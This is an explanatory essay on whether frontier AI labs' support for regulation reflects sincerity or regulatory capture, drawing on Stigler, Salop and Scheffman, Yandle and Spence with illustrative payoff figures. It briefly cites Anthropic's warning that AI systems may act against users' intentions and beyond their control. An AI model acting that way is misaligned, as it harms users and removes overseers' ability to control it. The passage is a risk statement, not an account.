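# When AI Labs Back Regulation of Themselves: Self-Binding Rules and Regulatory Capture

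## What is the dispute about AI labs that ask to be regulated?

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. Since 2023 the heads of these companies have asked governments to regulate their industry. Some observers take this as evidence that the labs believe what they say about the dangers of AI. Others suspect that the labs want rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow.

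The suspicion that regulation would benefit the AI labs requesting it is about as old as the requests. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), a paper on competition in the industry, noted that the chief executives of Google and OpenAI had just called for more regulation. It warned that this could entrench both companies, because large firms can more easily bear the high fixed costs of compliance. By July 2026 the requests had become detailed, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared three. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency able to block a model's release, like the regulator that certifies aircraft. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded standards body overseen by the government, like the one that polices American stockbrokers. Sam Altman of OpenAI preferred a US-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic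 Energy Agency.

### Why a worried company builds AI at all

Anthropic is at the centre of the dispute because it presents itself as the safety-minded lab. When it announced a $20 million gift to the advocacy group Public First Action, it said that people may use AI for cyberattacks or weapons, and that AI systems may act against their users' intentions and beyond their control (Anthropic, 2026). A company that believes this needs a reason to build such systems.

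One reason Anthropic has long given for building frontier AI models is political. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) summarises it as the idea that leading on AI earns influence in Washington. A company at the frontier knows first-hand what the newest models can do, so lawmakers listen to it, and it can argue for rules that match the risk. On this account, lobbying is part of the justification for building the models. If the company uses its influence to push for weak rules, or for none, it loses that part of the justification.

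A worried lab also has a reason to prefer law to acting alone. In a 2026 statement quoted in *Akash's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic argued that a pause by one lab would change who leads the race and accomplish much less than a pause that every leading lab could verify. A rule that binds all of them would avoid that problem.

### The kinds of rule

Many AI laws apply only to companies above a certain size, measured by training compute, revenue or spending, and a company large enough to fall under a given law is called a covered developer. Training compute, a common measure, is the total number of arithmetic operations used to produce a model. It is counted in FLOPs, which are operations on numbers with decimals. *Certified Safe* (2024), a paper on approval rules for frontier AI, cites an estimate that the compute used to train frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year.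 The cost of this compute keeps most companies from developing frontier models, regardless of the law.

Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and customers pay for access. This difference matters to regulators because a developer can withdraw a closed model but cannot recall copies of an open one.

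Most of the proposed rules have familiar counterparts.

- Licensing is a requirement to get government permission before training or releasing a model, as a driver needs a licence before taking a car on the road.
- Mandatory testing is a legal duty to have models evaluated for specified dangers, much as owners must bring in their cars for periodic inspection. The developer may run the tests, or the state, or an independent evaluator, meaning an outside body that tests a lab's models or reviews its risk assessments.
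- A transparency rule obliges a company to publish its safety plans and test results and to report incidents. It resembles the label on a food packet: the company must disclose, but needs nobody's approval to sell.
- Liability is legal responsibility to pay for harm after it occurs. The maker of a toaster that burns down a kitchen pays for the kitchen.

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law, which determines who makes the rules. For instance, a single national nutrition label spares food companies from printing a different one for each state. Preemption could make AI law stricter or looser, depending on what Congress replaces the state laws with, and Congress could in principle leave them unreplaced.

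### Support for regulation as proof of sincerity

The idea that a lab can prove itself by backing strict rules comes partly from people who doubt the labs. *What is up with Anthropic's public communications?*, a LessWrong comment written while California was debating an AI safety bill called SB 1047, argued that a "responsible AGI lab" must push for strong policies and tell the public that government must be ready to intervene quickly in an emergency. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) The commenter complained that Anthropic had instead joined TechNet, an industry group that opposed the bill.

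Anthropic has since made a similar argument in its own favour. In a February 2026 announcement, it said that effective governance "means more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less", and denied trying to hold back smaller developers. Amodei went further in an August 2026 post, writing that the company tries hard to make proposals that slow down frontier companies while giving smaller competitors an advantage (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*).

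Both sides are talking about self-binding regulation, meaning a rule that makes the lab backing it act differently than it otherwise would. Speeches about danger cost a company little and may even advertise the power of its product. A rule that can delay a release or lead to a fine costs money, so a company that cared only about profit would have less reason to ask for one. Economists call such an act a costly signal. It reveals a motive because an actor without that motive would find it too expensive.

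Law also binds a company in a way that its own promises do not, because its board cannot repeal a statute. Anthropic, for example, could change its own policy by publishing the change and getting its board's approval. The researcher Paul Christiano supported the labs' voluntary safety policies, but argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that they could not replace regulation, because some developers would never adopt them and nobody would adequately oversee those who did.

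### The exchange between Sacks and Clark

The White House replied bluntly to this reasoning in October 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, had given a talk at a conference in Berkeley and published the text on 13 October in *Import AI 431* (Clark, 2025). He said he was "deeply afraid" of systems that their makers grow without fully understanding. He urged the public to compel disclosure from the labs, telling people anxious about AI systems with the wrong goals, "Force us to publish details on this."

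David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, responded on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

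Regulatory capture steers regulation away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) traces the formal theory to the economist George Stigler, who held that industries generally acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit. In Sacks's version, as Kahn explains it, Anthropic uses fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, which then remove startups and open models from the market. Such rules are called entrenching regulation, which strengthens established firms by making it harder for others to enter or grow.

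The dispute arose over SB 53, a California transparency bill. The White House had supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Anthropic called "too blunt", according to Axios' *New AI battle*. After the moratorium failed, Anthropic endorsed SB 53. In The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing", since the company agreed with the administration in many areas, and said Anthropic had turned to California only because Congress had not acted. Clark argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could help the whole industry, and that AI should carry labels as food, medicine and aircraft do.

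A week later, Amodei (2025) added in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that SB 53 exempts companies with annual gross revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He also pointed out that tens of thousands of startups buy Anthropic's models, so harming startups would make no sense.

The exemption is a good answer to the charge that this bill burdens small firms. The point about customers is weaker, because an accusation of capture concerns only Anthropic's potential rivals. Those are the startups that train their own models, not the customers that build products on Anthropic's. Neither point addresses Sacks's wider worry that one state's law encourages others.

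Most of the people who joined the dispute had a stake in it. Axios asked whether Sacks could fairly accuse anyone of capture when he and others on the White House team came from wealthy Silicon Valley interests, and whether Anthropic could profess fear of AI while raising and spending billions to advance it. Reid Hoffman, the investor who called Anthropic "one of the good guys", was a partner at a firm that had invested in it (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). The argument resumed in August 2026, when Sacks, who had left his White House post, said that an AI regulatory agency would make models wait for approval and handicap the United States against China.

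### The complaint that labs back weak rules

Other critics think the labs ask for too little, and distrust the bills labs favour because they would bind the labs so lightly. Hashim made this case in October 2026, after the news site Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. The draft would have required outside evaluation of AI companies but let the evaluators certify themselves, and it would have overridden state laws on frontier AI. Hashim credited it with good provisions on company security but still judged it much weaker than a bill already before Congress. Anthropic's head of federal affairs conceded that the language on overriding state laws was not precise enough and promised to revise it. The technology writer Brian Merchant was harsher, calling the draft "remarkably self-serving" in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms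 govern the future* (2026).

The complaint extends to other companies besides Anthropic. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* reports that Google, Microsoft and others pressed the European Union to place duties on the businesses that use general-purpose models rather than on the companies that make them. A commenter on Christiano's post made a related objection to the labs' voluntary policies. The commenter argued that if governments enforce a risk framework the companies invented, the public gets a perception of safety while the companies keep building.

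This too is regulatory capture, which includes weakening rules as well as adding them. Sacks and Hashim want opposite things from government, but a single rule could justify both complaints. Suppose a law required a $10 million audit that no lab ever failed. A startup might not be able to afford it, while the largest labs would pay and change nothing.

### Intention, competition and danger

In this dispute, people often treat three separate questions as one: what the lab intends, how the rule affects competition, and whether the rule reduces danger. Answering one does not settle the others.

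Labs' intentions are the hardest to observe, and conscience and monopoly are not the only possible motives. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reported that AI executives wanted formal rules after the government had put export controls on Anthropic and managed the launch of an OpenAI model, because they found these improvised rules worse. In 2026, Anthropic said that it would expect to slow down if others verifiably did the same, and people disagreed about why. One participant in Akash's thread had heard acquaintances attribute the statement both to sincere alarm and to a wish to freeze the market before rivals caught up. Another asked how a pause could help Anthropic at all, since it would give competitors time to catch up.

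A rule can shut out a lab's rivals even if the lab backs it sincerely, because the rivals must pay to comply. The debate over open-weight models shows how a lab's argument can coincide with its interest. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) observed that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and that labs with closed models stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open ones. That potential gain is a reason to check the warning carefully, but it isn't evidence that the warning is false.

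A rule can reduce danger and still favour large firms. Kahn gives the example of restaurants. Big chains probably comply with food-safety law more easily than family businesses do, and the law may somewhat reduce the number of restaurants, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 and the public is better off with the rules. AI has far fewer competitors to lose, so the balance could be different there. Judging a rule means weighing the safety gained against the competition lost, and proof that a lab profits from the rule is evidence only about the competition lost.

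Six American measures have given the dispute most of its material:

- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047, a California bill to require safety measures from developers of the largest models.
- September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety protocols and protects whistleblowers.
- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act, a state law on frontier AI.
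- June 2026: An executive order calls for voluntary government access to top models before release, according to the legal publication Lawfare.
- July 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill for outside evaluation of frontier labs.
- By October 2026: Illinois has SB 315, which Hashim lists among the state laws on frontier AI that the FRONTIER Act would override.

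## How can a rule that burdens an industry profit its largest firms?

A rule that raises costs for a whole industry can still profit its largest firms. It can force competitors to charge more and discourage new ones from entering, and a large firm can gain more from those effects than it spends on complying. Economists described how this works in the 1970s and 1980s. The accusations against AI labs draw on their theories, often loosely.

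### Regulation as a product

Stigler (1971) treated regulation as a product that firms acquire from government, whereas economists had often explained it as a remedy for market failures such as pollution. Firms want the state's power to coerce, and Stigler listed four uses for it: direct subsidies, control over the entry of rivals, price-fixing, and rules on substitute and complementary products. According to notes on the article at adambrown.info, producers benefit more from limits on entry than from subsidies, because a subsidy attracts new competitors and its benefit soon fades.

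Stigler also had to explain why politicians supply such rules when consumers outnumber producers. They do so because small groups organise more easily. Suppose a rule costs 100 million consumers $1 each and brings ten firms $10 million each. Hardly any consumer will write to Congress over a dollar, but each firm can afford several lobbyists.

The theory has well-known weaknesses. Stigler's article acknowledges that an industry may have regulation "thrust upon it" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Quote of the Day*, 2018), but treats this as the exception. One retrospective in ProMarket (2021) objects that industries have opposed new regulations too often for this to be an exception, and that economists still lack a good theory of why regulation begins or ends. Another ProMarket article judges that Stigler overclaimed, but still values his main insight. These objections matter for AI because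 most of the rules in dispute are new or only proposed, and Stigler's theory explains such rules less well than it explains an agency that has dealt with the same companies for decades.

### Raising rivals' costs

Stigler explained why firms might want regulation in general. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when a particular burden is profitable. A firm that raises its rivals' costs gains an advantage by making their expenses rise more than its own. Salop and Scheffman compared this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its competitors give up. The large firm loses the most money because it sells the most, and any reward comes later. A firm that raises its rivals' costs can profit at once, even if every rival stays in business, and may spend very little. Their example is a mandatory product standard, which can exclude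 rivals "while being virtually costless to the predator".

A burden that looks the same for every firm can still raise some firms' costs more than others'. Salop and Scheffman cite an earlier analysis of an industry-wide wage contract, which raised costs most for the small firms because they relied more on labour than the dominant firms did.

Their model has one dominant firm and many small ones. When a rule makes each unit more expensive for the small firms to produce, they produce less and the market price rises. The dominant firm then sells at the higher price. It gains, even without changing its output, if

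A < M ÷ (1 + d ÷ (f × s)).

Here A is the rise in the dominant firm's average cost, and M is the rise in the small firms' marginal cost, meaning the cost of producing one more unit. The small firms' market share is f. The elasticities d and s measure how strongly customers' demand and the small firms' supply respond to price. The right-hand side is the rise in price.

Suppose the small firms have half the market, d is 0.5 and s is 1. The price then rises by half of M, so if the rule adds $1 to the small firms' cost per unit, the dominant firm gains as long as its own cost per unit rises by less than 50 cents. If customers would readily do without the product, d is large, so the price hardly rises and the strategy fails.

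Customers pay for this gain through higher prices. Salop and Scheffman add that a rule which makes the product more attractive may still leave customers better off. But they measure welfare only for customers and producers. Most of the case for AI safety rules concerns harm to third parties, such as the victims of a cyberattack, so a rule could reduce welfare by their measure and still be worth having.

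A year later, Salop, Scheffman and the law professor Warren Schwartz applied the idea to legislation in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (1984). They noted that a single regulation can raise both consumers' welfare and some producers' profits, so the public-interest and self-interested explanations for it can both be true. They also proposed a partial test of motive. If a rule could not plausibly increase a firm's profits by raising its rivals' costs, one can rule out the self-interested explanation. But passing that threshold does not prove self-interest, because a firm may support a profitable rule for other reasons.

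### A compliance cost of $20 million

A rule that costs every company $20 million a year takes 0.2% of revenue from a firm earning $10 billion and 20% from one earning $100 million. The smaller firm might well have to close, and a founder planning a similar company might not start it.

This difference alone does not make the large firm richer, since it has also lost $20 million. The cost is fixed, so it stays the same however much a company sells. Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory dealt with costs that vary with output. A fixed cost gives a company that stays in business little reason to raise its price, so the large firm gains mainly if the small one closes, cuts back or never starts.

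Suppose the large firm makes 50 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales. If the small firm closes and all its customers move to the large firm, the large firm gains $100 million in sales and $50 million in profit. After paying $20 million for compliance, it is $30 million better off. If three equally large firms divide those customers instead, each earns about $17 million from them and ends up about $3 million worse off. The small firm's present sales are therefore a fairly weak motive for backing the rule, much weaker than the chance that it would have grown into a $10 billion competitor.

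Delay can turn the large firm's gain into a loss. Suppose the rule also delays its next model by a month, and the model would have added $100 million in sales that month. At the same 50% profit margin, the delay costs the firm $50 million. Adding the $20 million cost of compliance brings the total to $70 million, which is more than the firm could earn by taking all of its rival's customers. The loss is smaller if the rule delays all competitors equally, because customers then have no better model to switch to. It is larger if a foreign or exempt company can release a similar model in the meantime.

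These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a rule's design can affect whether a large lab profits from it. The lab could profit from an annual audit but lose from a regulator with the power to block its releases, even if officials defend both on the same grounds. It would also lose from a rule that exempts its small competitors, because only the large lab would pay the $20 million.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

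Few companies publicly ask a legislature to put their rivals out of business. They need a more acceptable argument for a rule that would hurt those rivals, and often another group already supports the rule on principle. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle named this kind of alliance "bootleggers and Baptists", using the example of laws that ban the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, like them because they close the legal shops for a day. The two groups need not cooperate or even meet. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, and the bootleggers have money to spend on keeping it.

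The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the bootleggers-and-Baptists theory to AI, casting AI safety advocates as the Baptists. Large AI firms would then be the bootleggers. Anthropic is hard to place because its founders could share the safety advocates' beliefs while its shareholders profit from the rules.

The alliance lasts only as long as both groups want the same rule. A Baptist who wants less drinking should also want the police to arrest bootleggers, which the bootleggers oppose. Similarly, someone worried about dangerous AI wants a rule to bind the most capable labs first, with serious enforcement. A lab that wants protection from competitors would prefer a rule that is easy for it to meet and hard for them. Both might publicly praise the same bill, but they would ask for different amendments.

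### Making rules weaker

Large firms can profit from burdensome rules, but industry can also profit by weakening rules, which the scholars Daniel Carpenter and David Moss call corrosive capture. For example, a company might persuade lawmakers to drop a requirement or an agency not to enforce it.

Moving a duty onto the businesses that use an AI model, as Google, Microsoft and others sought in the European Union, has a similar effect. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses a mathematical model in which a regulator sets a minimum safety standard, a developer builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist company adapts it for a particular use. In a wide range of cases, a weak standard that applied only to the specialist made the product less safe than no standard at all. A plausible reason is that the developer can do less safety work when it knows the specialist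 must do some. Suitable standards for both companies improved safety and performance. The result shows that weak rules can backfire, but because the mathematical model is simplified, it is little evidence of how often real rules do.

The two forms of capture should lead to different lobbying. A lab that wants a barrier to entry would ask for demanding rules with high fixed costs that apply to companies of every size, and would resist exemptions for startups. A lab that wants to weaken regulation would oppose bills, ask for delay, prefer voluntary standards and seek exemptions for itself. Evidence for one form is often evidence against the other, so a critic who calls every position a lab takes "capture" is making a claim that no evidence could refute.

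A lab may lobby for a law that only requires what it already does. Such a law might head off a stricter one while also raising costs for competitors that are less prepared.

### What the experts told Wei and colleagues

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked people who follow AI policy closely which kind of capture they expected. The paper defines capture as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and goes against the public interest. Under this definition, a company's lobbying is not capture if it fails or if the resulting law is good for the public.

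They held 17 interviews, one of them with a group, in January and February 2024. Each lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and staff of think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly American but some European. None worked for a company developing general-purpose AI at the time. The interviewer asked what goals AI regulation should have and what the companies wanted, then showed a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most.

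| Channel of influence | Interviews naming it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: deciding which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy: direct lobbying, private meetings, dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture: shaping research through funding and computing resources | 10 |
| Information management: withholding or selecting what officials learn | 9 |
| Status: officials' deference to technical experts and admired executives | 7 |
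| Media capture: sponsored content, joint events, ties to journalists | 7 |

Agenda-setting included telling officials that regulation would cause the United States to lose a race with China. It also included the labs' own safety policies. Some experts worried that documents such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures the company will take as its models become more capable, had in effect set the agenda for legislation. Wei and colleagues add that such agenda-setting is not always harmful.

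Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted it was happening. The experts disagreed about why companies sometimes support regulation. One thought some companies sincerely prioritized public safety. Another said that sincere positions could be "accidentally or purposely co-opted" by more self-interested actors, which is close to Yandle's alliance. The former congressional staffer thought large companies might want to turn their existing practices into law so that competitors would have to match them. Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy.

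The study is a good guide to what informed observers believed in early 2024, but it doesn't measure how much influence companies had. The sample was small and not random. Showing interviewees a list of channels may have prompted some of their answers, and the study examined only harmful influence. It also warns that the patterns could change once governments begin to enforce rules.

AI Accountability Lab's later paper, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, used press reports instead of interviews. It sorted 100 articles, published around four policy events between 2023 and 2025, into 27 patterns of capture and counted 249 cases. This shows that journalists often reported such behaviour but, as with the interviews, cannot show how far the behaviour changed any law.

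### Why safety rules may be especially easy to capture

Metcalf (2025) argues in *AI safety and regulatory capture* that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture, in which powerful organisations use regulations to enrich themselves unjustly. A summary of the paper gives three reasons: the technology is complex, the stakes are high and a few large firms hold most of the power.

Each of these fits the older theory. Officials who do not understand a complex technology must ask the companies that build it, and *Law Proofing the Future* makes the same point about emerging technologies generally. When the stakes are high, politicians find it hard to vote against anything labelled safety. A handful of firms can organise more easily than thousands, as Stigler's account of small groups suggests.

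Metcalf supports caution about how governments write the rules, and reviews several proposed safeguards but finds none adequate. The argument concerns susceptibility to capture, so it can't establish that any particular bill is captured. It also applies as much to weakening rules as to tightening them. Officials who depend on the labs for information could accept an assurance that a danger is small as easily as a warning that it is large.

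Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies use the tools of AI safety to steer governments away from binding law and towards voluntary standards. They discuss three such tools. Both had posts at a Berkeley centre for AI safety research, so this is partly criticism from within the field.

The most developed argument concerns evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do. In their voluntary safety policies, companies promise to add safeguards if tests show that a model is dangerously capable, and they describe the tests as rigorous enough to support these promises. When facing legislation, they call the same science "nascent". Anthropic's 2024 letter on SB 1047 called this "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early", and OpenAI had also used the word "nascent" in comments to the US government in 2023. More research then makes the tests look more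 rigorous, which strengthens the case for relying on the voluntary promises.

Releasing models openly can serve a similar purpose. Google asked the European Union to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, and the final law contains a broad exemption. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, sought exceptions for open models in SB 1047. The third tool is alignment, the techniques that steer a model towards intended values. Yew and Judge think letting AI systems supervise other AI systems could make it harder to tell which person or company is responsible when something goes wrong.

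Yew and Judge do not say that these tools fail to improve safety or that the companies are insincere. Their evidence is mostly what companies have written, so it is stronger on how an argument could benefit a company than on why the company made it. The labs' two statements about evaluations are also compatible, because a test can be good enough to guide a company's own decision but still too immature to write into a statute. A lab that kept calling the science too immature as the tests improved would support Yew and Judge's suspicion.

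### Do large technology companies seek barriers to entry?

In reply to the charge of entrenchment, Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that large technology companies have seldom lobbied for barriers to entry. Ball is nevertheless doubtful about a central AI regulator.

Much of the evidence supports Ball's view. Wei and colleagues heard that trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and reported that many companies supported regulation much less in private than in public. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes large parts of the technology industry fighting SB 1047 "with all their might".

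The fight over SB 1047, however, is a weak test of whether large AI companies want regulation to keep out competitors. The bill would have raised costs for the largest developers but for few of their smaller rivals, so even a company that cared only about keeping out competitors had good reason to oppose it. A better test would be how the same companies respond to a costly rule that also covers startups.

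The two interviewees who doubted the entry-barrier story gave different reasons. One said that AI developers had yet to commercialise their products successfully and so had no market to protect. That is no longer true, because the labs now have large businesses. The other said that regulatory barriers are irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. This argument is still persuasive at the frontier, where $20 million for compliance would add only 2% to that cost, but much less so for a company that trains smaller models cheaply or adapts an open one.

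Ball's claim also fits some companies better than others. Google and Microsoft have many businesses that a new regulator might disturb, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI depend on AI models for their revenue. The agency Amodei wants, which could block releases, comes close to the control over entry on Stigler's list. Whether Anthropic would gain from such an agency depends on how long it delayed Anthropic's models compared with other companies' models.

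Finally, a barrier can appear without anyone lobbying for it. Ball observes that a threshold set at today's frontier will cover many more models as the technology advances, and will eventually cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply.

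## When does backing a costly rule show that a lab is sincere?

A lab's support for a rule can be a costly signal, but it shows sincerity only if an insincere lab would have found the support too expensive. Cost alone proves little, since companies also spend heavily on advertising and people don't treat that as evidence of good motives.

### Spence's job applicants

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) works out this condition for job applicants. An employer cannot tell in advance how productive an applicant will be, and every applicant has a reason to claim to be good. The employer can see applicants' education, which takes time, money and effort. In Spence's example, applicants learn nothing useful from their education, but it can still help the employer judge who is productive if productive people find it easier to acquire.

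A less productive worker is worth 1 to the employer and a more productive worker is worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive worker 1 and the more productive worker 0.5. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else, so enough education raises a worker's pay by 1. The less productive worker would pay y* for that raise, and refuses if y* is above 1. The more productive worker would pay y* ÷ 2, and accepts if y* is below 2. Education therefore separates the two groups when

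1 < y* < 2.

A job requirement can be so high that no applicant meets it, or low enough that all of them may. If they all meet it, the employer learns nothing from it, although any applicant who didn't would be at a disadvantage. Published safety policies may have reached that point. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic released the first one in 2023. Having such a policy is now weak evidence of a company's motives, though lacking one would look bad.

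Labs differ from Spence's job applicants in two ways. First, the applicants look for work too rarely to build a reputation for honest signals, whereas labs make promises year after year and can lose people's trust. Second, Spence's employer eventually learns how productive each worker is and corrects any mistake, but outsiders may never learn why a lab backed a bill, so a wrong belief about its motives can last.

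### Two labs and three choices

Suppose one lab cares only about profit, another would also give up money to reduce danger, and the public cannot tell which is which. Each can back a rule that binds every lab, back a rule that binds mainly itself, or stay silent. A rule would bind mainly one lab if, for example, only that lab exceeded the rule's size threshold.

The table reuses the earlier example's $20 million compliance cost and $50 million loss from a delayed model. It assumes that a lab loses no sales when the rule delays all its competitors equally, and that the lab's support decides whether the rule passes. All figures are invented and in millions of dollars.

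| | Back a rule for every lab | Back a rule mainly for itself | Stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodwill from customers, recruits and officials | +30 | +30 | 0 |
| Compliance | −20 | −20 | 0 |
| Sales lost to competitors | 0 | −50 | 0 |
| **Total for the profit-motivated lab** | **+10** | **−40** | **0** |
| Value the safety-motivated lab puts on the reduced danger | +100 | +60 | 0 |
| **Total for the safety-motivated lab** | **+110** | **+20** | **0** |

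Both labs gain from backing the industry-wide rule, so their support doesn't help an observer tell them apart. If the rule also raised smaller rivals' costs, the profit-motivated lab would have even more reason to back it. The one-lab rule does separate them, because the profit-motivated lab would lose $40 million and stays silent, while the safety-motivated lab comes out $20 million ahead by its own values.

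However, the safety-motivated lab strongly prefers the industry-wide rule to the one-lab rule. If each lab can back only one rule, both will back the industry-wide rule, and an observer can't tell which lab is safety-motivated. An observer learns most when no industry-wide rule is available, or when a lab accepts limits beyond those in an industry-wide rule.

Even the one-lab rule works as a signal only if goodwill is worth between $10 million and $70 million. The rule costs either lab $70 million before goodwill, so if goodwill were worth more than that, the profit-motivated lab would back the rule too. If goodwill were worth less than $10 million, the safety-motivated lab would also stay silent. Spence adds that a signal can fail when it is available only in amounts that are too small or too large. Labs have a similar problem because they can endorse only the bills that exist, although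 a large lab can also draft its own.

Industry-wide restraint seems to attract many kinds of lab. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune (2026)). Signing required little sacrifice, because the statement did not commit anyone to slowing down. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is a good reason to coordinate, but a purely commercial lab might agree for the same reason.

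### What makes support cheap

An endorsement is costly to a lab only to the extent that it changes what happens to the lab. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes several kinds of costly signal in AI, including those whose costs come at the start, such as a large investment in testing facilities, and those whose costs come later. Endorsing a bill is mostly the second kind, since the lab pays for compliance only if the bill becomes law.

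Suppose a lab's support raises the chance that the one-lab rule passes from 5% to 10%. The expected cost of that support is 5% of $70 million, or $3.5 million, and the lab gains its $30 million of goodwill whether or not the rule passes, so the profit-motivated lab would back it. The expected cost is the same if support raises the chance from 90% to 95%, so endorsing a bill that is almost certain to pass is about as cheap as endorsing one that is almost certain to fail. On these figures, the profit-motivated lab would refuse only if its support raised the chance of passage by more than about 43 percentage points.

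A lab's support for a bold proposal is weaker evidence of sincerity when the proposal has little chance of becoming law. When Amodei argued in June 2026 that the government should be able to block dangerous AI, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) noted that Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. Such support is still some evidence, because asking for regulation can make a company enemies, as it did for Anthropic at the White House, even if the bill fails.

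A lab also gives up little by supporting a rule it already follows. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier labs already followed. The law would still take away the option of dropping those practices, and Anthropic warned that competition might otherwise tempt labs to cut back on safety and disclosure. That option can be valuable to a lab. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. In its SB 53 endorsement, Anthropic also asked for more detailed disclosure of safety tests than the bill required. How much that request shows about Anthropic's sincerity depends on how much of the detail it was already publishing.

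Goodwill can be worth a lot to a lab. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that other companies took more interest in the practice once candidates gave them that reason. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

Investors may not mind restraint either. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's share price is weak evidence, especially since the stock had dipped below its offer price the week before.

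Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, is more suspicious. Anthropic said its model Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release, its valuation jumped, and two months later the company began selling the model with added guardrails. A company might do this because it was using fear as marketing or because it had waited until it had built the guardrails.

Amodei calls the competition to be responsible a "Race to the Top". The more profitable this competition makes responsible practices, the less a lab's restraint reveals about its motives, because a profit-motivated lab will adopt them too. Spence made the same point about education, which may stop working as a signal if it is so productive relative to its cost that everyone invests heavily in it.

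Finally, a lab may back a strict-sounding rule because it expects to influence how officials apply it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that frontier developers make a "strong argument" that their models will not cause catastrophe, but Anthropic concedes there that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. A regulator that relies on the labs for expertise might accept a weak argument. If the profit-motivated lab expected lenient enforcement to cut the cost of the one-lab rule from $70 million to $25 million, the $30 million of goodwill would be enough for it to back the rule. Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which arguments are adequate, which would help if those third parties were independent.

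### Why a sincere lab may want rules for everyone

A sincere lab can have good reasons to refuse a rule that binds it alone. Anthropic argues that pausing alone would mostly change who leads the race, and the same objection applies to such a rule. Anthropic adds in its policy that the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Since February 2026, the company has therefore separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry.

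Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likens the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both held back. A law that binds everyone can solve the problem.

The payoff table leaves out this difficulty because it assumes that one lab's restraint reduces danger by an amount worth $60 million. If customers moved to less careful labs, the reduction would be smaller, and the danger might even rise. The safety-motivated lab stays silent too when the reduction is worth less than $40 million. Refusing a one-lab rule is therefore weak evidence of insincerity, even though backing one can be strong evidence of sincerity.

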